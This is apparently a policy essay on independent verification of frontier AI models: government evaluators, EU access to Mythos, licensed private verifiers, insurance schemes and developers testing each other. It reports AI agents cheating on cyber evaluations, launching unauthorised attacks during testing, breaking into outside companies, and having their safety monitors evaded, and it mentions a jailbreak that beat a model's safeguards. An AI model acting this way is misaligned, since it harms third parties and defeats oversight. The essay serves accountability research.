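None of the three has both technical skill and legal power. AISI has the best public record of technical work but relies on developers' consent. The AI Office can compel a company but may lack the staff to make good use of what it obtains. The US government has shown that it can force a model offline within hours, but it did so through export law. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Commerce Department's order of 12 June as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department's own testing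 centre had no comparable power. Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if their developers agreed.

### GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how much a skilled evaluator can do without legal power. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, a 32-step attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic was keeping the similarly capable Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI planned to sell GPT-5.5 widely and rely on safeguards to block its most dangerous uses.

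OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier flagged anything related to cybersecurity, and a second AI system then decided whether to block the reply. OpenAI could also investigate or ban suspicious accounts, and it reserved some abilities for defenders whose identity it had checked. Training alone left gaps. On a deliberately difficult set of requests drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's cyber policy 92.8 per cent of the time, down from 96.4 per cent for GPT-5.4.

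AISI's universal jailbreak, which took six hours to develop, defeated these safeguards even in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes, but the version AISI received for retesting had a configuration problem. AISI therefore couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

At release, people outside the company knew that the model was very capable, that a skilled team had beaten an earlier version of its safeguards in less than a day, and that OpenAI had since changed them. OpenAI also said that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its external testing campaigns, but it reported those campaigns separately from AISI's test, so this claim did not necessarily cover AISI's attack. It said that later configurations held up better against jailbreak strategies seen earlier,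 but not whether AISI's was one of them. No independent party had established whether the same attack still worked, whether a small variation would revive it, or how long the same team would need to find another.

Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on. This is slightly unfair to the campaigns, which involved outside experts, although OpenAI selected and reported the results. He also acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust. The configuration problem could easily have been an innocent mistake, and OpenAI disclosed it in its system card.

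A regulator with the power to delay the release could have told OpenAI to send a working version and wait. Repeating a known attack should take much less time than inventing it, so testers might have learned within a day or two whether the attack still worked. A search for other weaknesses would have taken longer. Testers can nearly always find something else to try, so a regulator that waits until they run out of ideas might never approve a release. A fixed testing period, such as two weeks from when the company delivers the exact version it will sell, would give the company a date to plan around and a reason to get the configuration right.

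OpenAI put more effort into its own testing for its next model, GPT-5.6, and reported spending more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That equals about 80 processors running for a year. Such a search may well find more weaknesses than a small team of experts would, but the developer is still reporting on its own fixes.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

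AISI was able to test an early version of GPT-5.5. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, it gave the model to AISI but to no EU institution. AISI soon published its own evaluation. The EU's AI Office studied the model without access to it, and its director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access. In the same week, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. These details come from LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

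On 11 May, Politico reported that OpenAI was talking with the European Commission about access to one of its own cyber-capable models. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer access, which he presented as a way to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other infrastructure. He said the company was also contacting EU member states.

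OpenAI's offer could help with defence, because a model that finds flaws in a power company's software is useful whoever built the model. But the Commission couldn't use it to find out what Mythos could do. The offer also put the Commission in a slightly awkward position, since OpenAI was offering a benefit to an authority that would soon enforce rules against it. Competition between developers gave European officials more choice, but the companies still decided what to offer.

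Over the weekend before 1 June, Anthropic changed course and told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to settle how ENISA would use the model securely, and an ENISA source told Agence Europe that access was not confirmed.

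The US government then issued its export order of 12 June. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order applied to every foreign person, including safety testers working for allied governments as well as hackers working for hostile states.

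*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 June that some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the networking company Cisco, had kept the older preview version despite the order, while ENISA was cut off. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and on 10 September it confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The confirmation came more than three months after Anthropic's offer and about five months after AISI got the preview. The success was only partial, because ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did AISI, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

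Both Anthropic and the US government contributed to the delay. Anthropic's choices explain it in April and May. The negotiations were already difficult because the two sides disagreed about the type and scope of ENISA's access, and the American order then complicated them further. Some of the caution about access was reasonable, since anyone given a model that can break into computers needs to handle it securely.

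The legal powers may have helped at the end. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. In September he credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. A company may well cooperate more when it knows an order could follow, but the timing alone can't show that. The model went to ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, while the enforcement powers belong to the Commission. ENISA's access will help the AI Office do its job only if the two share what they learn.

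Sioli's account also points to a gap in her office's authority. She said Anthropic would have to accept the office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU, and she spoke of Mythos's obligations in terms of a future general release. A developer that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use, or sells it only in America, could argue that European law doesn't cover it, and outsiders know least about such models.

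Europe's lack of access to Mythos probably did less damage than the political argument suggested. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and repair their own weaknesses. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, said that Europe also needed to get the basics right, including implementing existing cybersecurity law. By then, 21 of the 27 member states had passed national versions of the NIS2 directive, one of the main laws. The delay mattered more for assurance, because for five months European officials who wanted evidence about Mythos had to rely on Anthropic or on the one European government body with access to it.

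### When the White House supervises the evaluator

A government evaluator can also become the only source of assurance. If only that evaluator may examine a model, or only it may disclose its findings, the public depends on the officials who control the evaluator. The American centre moved some way in this direction during 2026.

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, but within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has since also been its acting director.

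White House officials also limited what the centre could publish. In May they had it remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new executive order. The centre continued to test models and share its findings within the government. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by November.

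On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives the official explanation that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

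The Associated Press followed on 8 November, citing two former government officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it described Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned, and promised continued American leadership.

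The evidence for the new reporting line is fairly good, since the October story cited a White House official who defended the plan and the November story relied on different sources. Neither story describes a case in which the White House changed a test result. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think officials close to the President may get more attention and money, which is plausible for a centre with $10 million a year. But an informal arrangement is a poor way to do this, because a formal one would at least leave a record of who gave instructions, which Congress or a court could later examine.

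The risk is greater because the government has other interests in the results. During 2026 it was buying models for its armed forces, fighting Anthropic in court and promoting American dominance in AI. A report that an Anthropic model was unusually safe, or that a favoured supplier's model was not, would have embarrassed someone in the administration. Dillingham and colleagues worried about this kind of conflict, so they did not trust executive agencies to check whether a model was secretly loyal to the executive. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

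Some developers also want the centre to be stronger. In June, OpenAI praised its technical skill and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer an evaluator it knows, particularly if the alternative is security officials who might delay a release. But a company that expects to pass also benefits from a government test that customers trust.

Legislators could make it harder for a government to interfere with such a body. They could give its director a fixed term, set its budget themselves and require it to publish at least a summary of every assessment by a set date. When security officials removed something from a report, the full version could go to a legislative committee that includes opposition members. These measures would make interference slower and more visible, though they would not stop a determined government.

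### Expertise and cooperation between governments

Formal independence is of little use to an evaluator that can't keep up with the models. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the simpler example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which a tester who checks only the final booking will miss. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

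AISI has done a good deal of original work. It developed an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and it has tested the monitors that companies use to watch their internal AI. Some of its findings are unwelcome to the companies that give it access. In September it published evidence that GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Its willingness to publish this is encouraging for anyone who fears that voluntary access makes an evaluator timid. Governments still have to recruit from the small group of people who understand these systems, many of whom have worked for the developers. Burns's removal suggests that having worked for a developer can count against a candidate in Washington.

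Skilled testers can also cause accidents. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents under test at AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident itself, and in October it described changes to its test security and examined why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. The episode supports the developers' argument that every additional party with a powerful model, even a government laboratory, adds some risk. It also makes it more plausible that the long discussion of secure access for ENISA reflected real security concerns.

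Cooperation between governments can reduce the number of separate tests and share scarce expertise. In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has since made agreements with Germany and Australia, and an international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods. If three governments each need four weeks with a new model and take turns, the developer waits 12 weeks. One joint test could take four weeks, and each government could still draw its own conclusions from the same records.

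A second government could also act as a check on the first, because a White House official can't give orders to British testers. But AISI can't examine an American model that its developer withholds, as reportedly happened with Mythos 5.1, and an American export order could stop a willing developer from sharing one. Models that anyone can download avoid both problems. In July, after the White House had told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments, AISI published the two institutes' joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber capability. The White House had little reason to object to that result, so nobody yet knows whether AISI could publish joint findings that the White House wanted to keep quiet.

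## The case for several competing verifiers

In 2026 the White House stopped the American testing centre from publishing its assessments, and Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK's institute. Both cases did damage because so much depended on one assessor. Advocates of competing verifiers want enough assessors, public or private, that no single one is essential. A regulator could then dismiss a bad assessor without leaving a developer unchecked, and a developer that fell out with one assessor would have to deal with another. The benefit shrinks if all the assessors make the same mistakes.

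Some advocates want the state to license private verifiers and require developers to hire one. Others want developers to be required to buy insurance, so that an insurer loses money if it misjudges a developer. Developers can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls her version a regulatory market, which she set out with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets*. The government first decides what outcome it wants, such as a low enough chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Private firms propose ways to test for that outcome, and the government licenses those whose methods look adequate. American bills call these firms independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Each developer must hire and pay a licensed firm. The government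 supervises the verifiers instead of the models, and can take away the licence of any that does its job badly.

The work is divided this way because officials understand AI less well than the companies do, and any test written into a regulation will soon be out of date. A verifier that invents a better test can start using it at once and may win customers as a result. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the federal version largely because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law.

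In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) base their argument on the summer's incidents. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the licensing model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Freedman and Hadfield say the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This point is stronger for Anthropic, whose break-ins nobody had detected at the time, than for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed the attack. A verifier with regular access to Anthropic's logs might have found the break-ins sooner.

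*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a voluntary variant proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball. A developer that met the standards of a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This protection gives developers a reason to join, but it also makes certification very valuable, so developers are more tempted to look for a body that grants it easily.

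### What California enacted

California's SB 813, sponsored by Fathom, was originally close to Ball's version but changed a great deal, mainly in what a developer would gain from a favourable assessment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors more generally.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would designate verifiers | What the developer would gain |
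|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | A defence against claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | A certificate for its model |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a seven-member commission | An assessment against an "advanced safety standard" |
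| As enacted | The Government Operations Agency | An audit that a court may consider |

*SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, objected early to the legal defence, warning that immunity relieves companies of the duty to act carefully and leaves victims to bear the loss. It also noted that applicants would audit their own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to work in the market the bill would help create, and had told the committee's staff that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify.

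By May 2025 the immunity had become a presumption, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). The bill's opponents in January 2026 included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which seldom agree. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes the technology trade group TechNet's objection that the bill lacked "clear incentives and sufficient guardrails". The June draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), still included the commission and a lower, "minimum compliance" standard, but the legislature removed both before passing the bill.

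The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Verifiers may charge "reasonable market rates", but their pay may not depend on the result. Each must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

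The legislature also dropped a provision that would have let the state revoke a verifier's status if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity and incompetence, which the agency could perhaps infer from a run of accidents among a verifier's clients. But the California law mostly judges verifiers by their conduct, rather than by outcomes as in Hadfield's design.

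AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with the state's AI rules without registering, and the public can report misconduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if their interests would compromise their independence. Earlier drafts would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, or auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the enacted law includes neither ban, so an auditor who waits until the audit ends to seek a job seems to be within the rules.

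*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". The bill gives customers a way to tell qualified verifiers from unqualified ones, which they currently lack. But a developer that hires no verifier loses little except some evidence that could help it in court.

### The FRONTIER Act

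A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to Hadfield's design. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the outcome that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a weapon or escape from the developer's control. Weighing benefits against such a risk requires a great deal of judgement. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result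 and still disagree about whether a model that speeds up medical research should be allowed a slightly higher risk of helping a terrorist.

Developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. An earlier discussion draft would have required audits of developers with revenues above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The verifier could ask for unredacted records and interview staff, and its work would also cover models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more to say whether that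 is enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

This would give private assessors much of the legal power they lack today. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, whereas METR and Apollo Research can currently only complain in public.

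However, the verifiers would all depend on a single official. An Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Secretary, would license them and could revoke their licences. The department's testing centre came under White House control in 2026. An administration that wanted more lenient assessments of a company it favoured could license friendly verifiers or look for reasons to revoke a strict one's licence. But the bill limits the grounds for revocation and provides for expert panels to advise on licences, which would make such interference easier to see.

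The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in this area. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as targets. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers. Pre-emption is one of the main political obstacles to the bill. When the discussion draft appeared, the conservative Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter".

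### Shopping for a lenient verifier

The central objection to all these schemes is that the developer chooses its own verifier. Suppose the state has licensed three verifiers, and each would require a different amount of extra safety work before approving the same model. Each week of delay would cost the developer $20 million in lost sales.

| Verifier | Extra work it demands | Cost of the delay |
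|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12 weeks | $240 million |
| Moderate | 6 weeks | $120 million |
| Lenient | 2 weeks | $40 million |

The developer saves $200 million by hiring the lenient verifier, so the strict one could work for free and still lose the customer. If other developers reason the same way, the strict firm must relax its demands or close. This can happen without bribery or lying, because the lenient verifier may sincerely believe that two weeks is enough and win business as a result.

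Advocates reply that a reputation for strictness can be worth paying for. Freedman and Hadfield compare verification with financial audits, which became an expected sign of a company's credibility. A hospital or a bank might well prefer a model that the strict firm had approved. For the developer in the example, that preference would have to bring in at least $200 million in extra business. Customers would also need to know which verifier is strict, and they can't learn this from approval rates, since a strict verifier may approve nearly every model if its clients are careful.

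The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence to deter lenient verification. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved fell short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This works fairly well for faults that soon come to light, but less well for those that rarely surface, which include most catastrophic risks. Suppose a lenient verifier earns $2 million a year from a client and its licence is worth $20 million. If a missed fault has a 50 per cent chance of surfacing within the year, the verifier's expected loss is $10 million. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the expected loss is $200,000, far less than the client pays.

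The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This is understandable, because a single claim could bankrupt a small firm and few would take the work without the protection. But it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence, although Fathom describes the bill's verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes".

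Several other remedies would target the developer's choice of verifier. The state could assign verifiers at random. In the example, the average wait would then be just under seven weeks, and the strict firm would get a third of the work however unpopular it was. The state could also order a second assessment. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary do this to reproduce a verifier's findings, and frequent second assessments would make lenient approvals riskier. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers are independent and whether there are enough of them.

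Most of these measures are still only proposals for AI. The exception is pay that doesn't depend on the result, which OpenAI already offers its outside testers, but a developer can still hire someone else the next year. Outside AI, researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat have tested random assignment, payment from a common fund and repeat checks together on pollution auditors. The earliest American evidence on AI may come from Connecticut, where a new law lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them.

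Developers may also have too few verifiers to choose from. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI provided free. A new firm would have to find that money or accept free credits too. Under the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, only a few companies would have to hire a verifier, so losing one client could cost a verifier a large part of its income. In a market this small, developers could again depend on one or two assessors, which competition was supposed to prevent, and verifiers would still be under pressure to please their clients.

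### Insurers as verifiers

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, objects to letting developers choose their own verifiers and proposes that the law require them to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer would examine a developer before insuring it, charge more if it looked dangerous, and might insist that it fix problems. If the insurer was too lenient, it would pay the resulting claims from its own capital. Developers could still shop around, but an insurer that undercharged them all would expect to lose money.

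Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the example of the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and improved the city's firefighting equipment. LawAI adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains from fire protection that no single homeowner would pay for, because a fireproof house also protects the houses next to it.

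Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025) argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall where companies already have too little reason to be careful, for example because they couldn't pay for the damage they might cause or because competition pushes them to hurry. Both conditions probably hold for AI developers. Whether an insurer makes them safer depends on the kind of insurer and risk.

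Insurance gives the developer a good incentive only when the cover is somewhere near the size of the harm. Suppose the strict verifier's ten extra weeks of work would cost the developer $200 million and cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. For a policy that pays $1 billion, the insurer's expected claims would fall from $10 million a year to $1 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the developer would gain only $9 million a year, so it would rather pay the higher premium. For a policy that pays $100 billion, the saving would be $900 million a year, and the work would clearly be worth doing.

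No ordinary insurer would write the larger policy, because insurers can promise only what their capital can support. Trout (2024) therefore proposed a government programme for the largest losses. Developers would pay a fee for each big training run, and independent experts would model the risks and carry out safety research. Trout recommended basing the fee on the effective computing power used in training. If computing power alone set the fee, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for models of the same size. If the fee also reflected safety, someone would have to judge how safe each developer was, and the government would again be the single assessor.

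Another way to raise money is a catastrophe bond, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators could make a condition of a licence. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but they lose some or all of their investment if a defined disaster happens. These bonds draw on far more capital than insurers have, and investors would have reason to want good information about the developer. But $10 billion of bonds would cover 1 per cent of a trillion-dollar disaster.

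Developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would have a reason to watch the others, because one company's disaster would raise everyone's premiums. The law would have to forbid a developer from setting up its own insurer, since the developer would then be assessing itself.

Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI comparable to car insurers' records of millions of accidents, and even smaller losses are difficult to price. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers can't see which models their business customers use, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safety controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never learned to check customers' security well enough to make them safer. That precedent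 casts doubt on the idea that insurers will become good assessors once their own money is at stake, since they may just raise prices or leave the market.

The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, which cites the Financial Times. Another insurer, Mosaic, said that AI was too much of a "black box". A few new policies exist. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, describes one for small and medium businesses from HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re. Its examples include an AI-run heating system that creates a slip hazard, and a chatbot's installation guide that leads to water damage. Insurers will learn from such claims how to price similar ones, but they won't learn much about a model that helps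 make a pathogen.

Freedman and Hadfield think verification has to come first, because insurers need a trusted outside assessment before they can price a policy. If they are right, verification and insurance are more compatible than the argument between their supporters suggests. An insurer could hire the strict verifier and make its report a condition of cover. The verifier would do the same work with the same access, but its customer, the insurer, would lose money if the verifier missed something. The law would still have to require insurance, because otherwise a developer that disliked the report could go uninsured.

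### When developers test each other

Rival developers already have the skills and computing power that new verifiers lack, and a motive to find faults. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of its models' external safeguards, such as filters on requests and replies, because they would have interfered with the tests. The models were still trained to refuse some requests.

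OpenAI tested for jailbreaks, false statements, scheming, and whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. The Claude models followed instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions designed to provoke false statements, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which is safer depends on the user. A doctor may prefer no answer to a wrong one, but a model becomes less useful if it keeps declining.

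Anthropic looked at flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Anthropic learned that a rival's model outscored its own on tests Anthropic had designed, so the result is hard to dismiss as unfair. OpenAI learned that two of its widely used models gave too much help to people with bad intentions. It said that GPT-5, released after the testing, had improved on misuse, flattery and false statements. The exchange covered only models already on sale, so Anthropic could not test GPT-5, and the improvement was again OpenAI's own claim.

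In such an exchange, a company gains if its rival looks unsafe, but it also knows that the rival is about to publish a report on it, so both may prefer to be polite. Each also needs the other's permission to test its models. Around the time of the exchange, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, but said that access for safety testing would continue.

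Nothing on the same scale seems to have followed in 2026. The nearest equivalent was Amazon's test of Fable 5 in June, since Amazon trains its own models as well as working with Anthropic. After the 18-day suspension that followed, a developer may want firm rules about who receives the results before it invites a competitor to look for faults.

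## Whether outsiders can see enough to check a claim

Outside auditors, governments and competing verifiers are useful only if they can find out whether a developer's claim is true. Developers often object that outsiders lack context. A low score or an employee's offhand remark may mean something different to people who work on the model every day. Critics answer that outsiders would soon pick up the context if companies gave them access to the evidence and let them question the people who produced it.

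The two complaints overlap because much of the context is secret. NDTV cites a person familiar with the talks between evaluators and developers, who said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted part of the critics' case in November 2026, writing in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced that reviewers can form a clearer picture when they have more access.

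Outsiders can find faults that insiders have missed. METR's *Updates* include two examples from 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Insiders can overlook a fault for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, the company disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months.

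An outsider needs little context to show that a monitor can be evaded, because one successful evasion proves it. A claim that a model can't do something is much harder to check, because no single observation can confirm it.

### METR's review of the automated-research claim

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research can serve as an early sign of what models could do in other fields because it is the field Anthropic understands best.

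Anthropic couldn't base the first step on test scores, because its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* appeared on 8 May 2026, after two months of work and correspondence with Anthropic. METR saw the survey questions, which Anthropic hadn't published, and noticed that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1 per cent. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but the survey couldn't show this even if all 16 people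 chose the lowest answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent", or letting people write in any figure.

Five of the 16 respondents didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to believe that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, but thought an employee might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it wouldn't have caught a misreading in the opposite direction among the other eleven.

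In summarising the results, Anthropic wrongly wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one non-answer. METR rated this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR published a second version of its review that assumed the correction, but METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

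The wording of the survey may also have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter precautions, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor. It had more doubt that employees could answer accurately even with neutral wording, because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work. In a survey of its own that month, METR (2026) called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

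Anthropic's argument also had a larger gap. Its claim that AI research had not been fully automated could be true, and progress might still speed up enough to cause the dangers it was trying to rule out. This could happen if a model wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether the claim, even if true, was enough to call the risk low.

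METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. But it thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic's private answers, including examples of the model's mistakes, provided some of the missing evidence. METR said it still needed evidence from outside the company, which came mainly from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the model's months of public use without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

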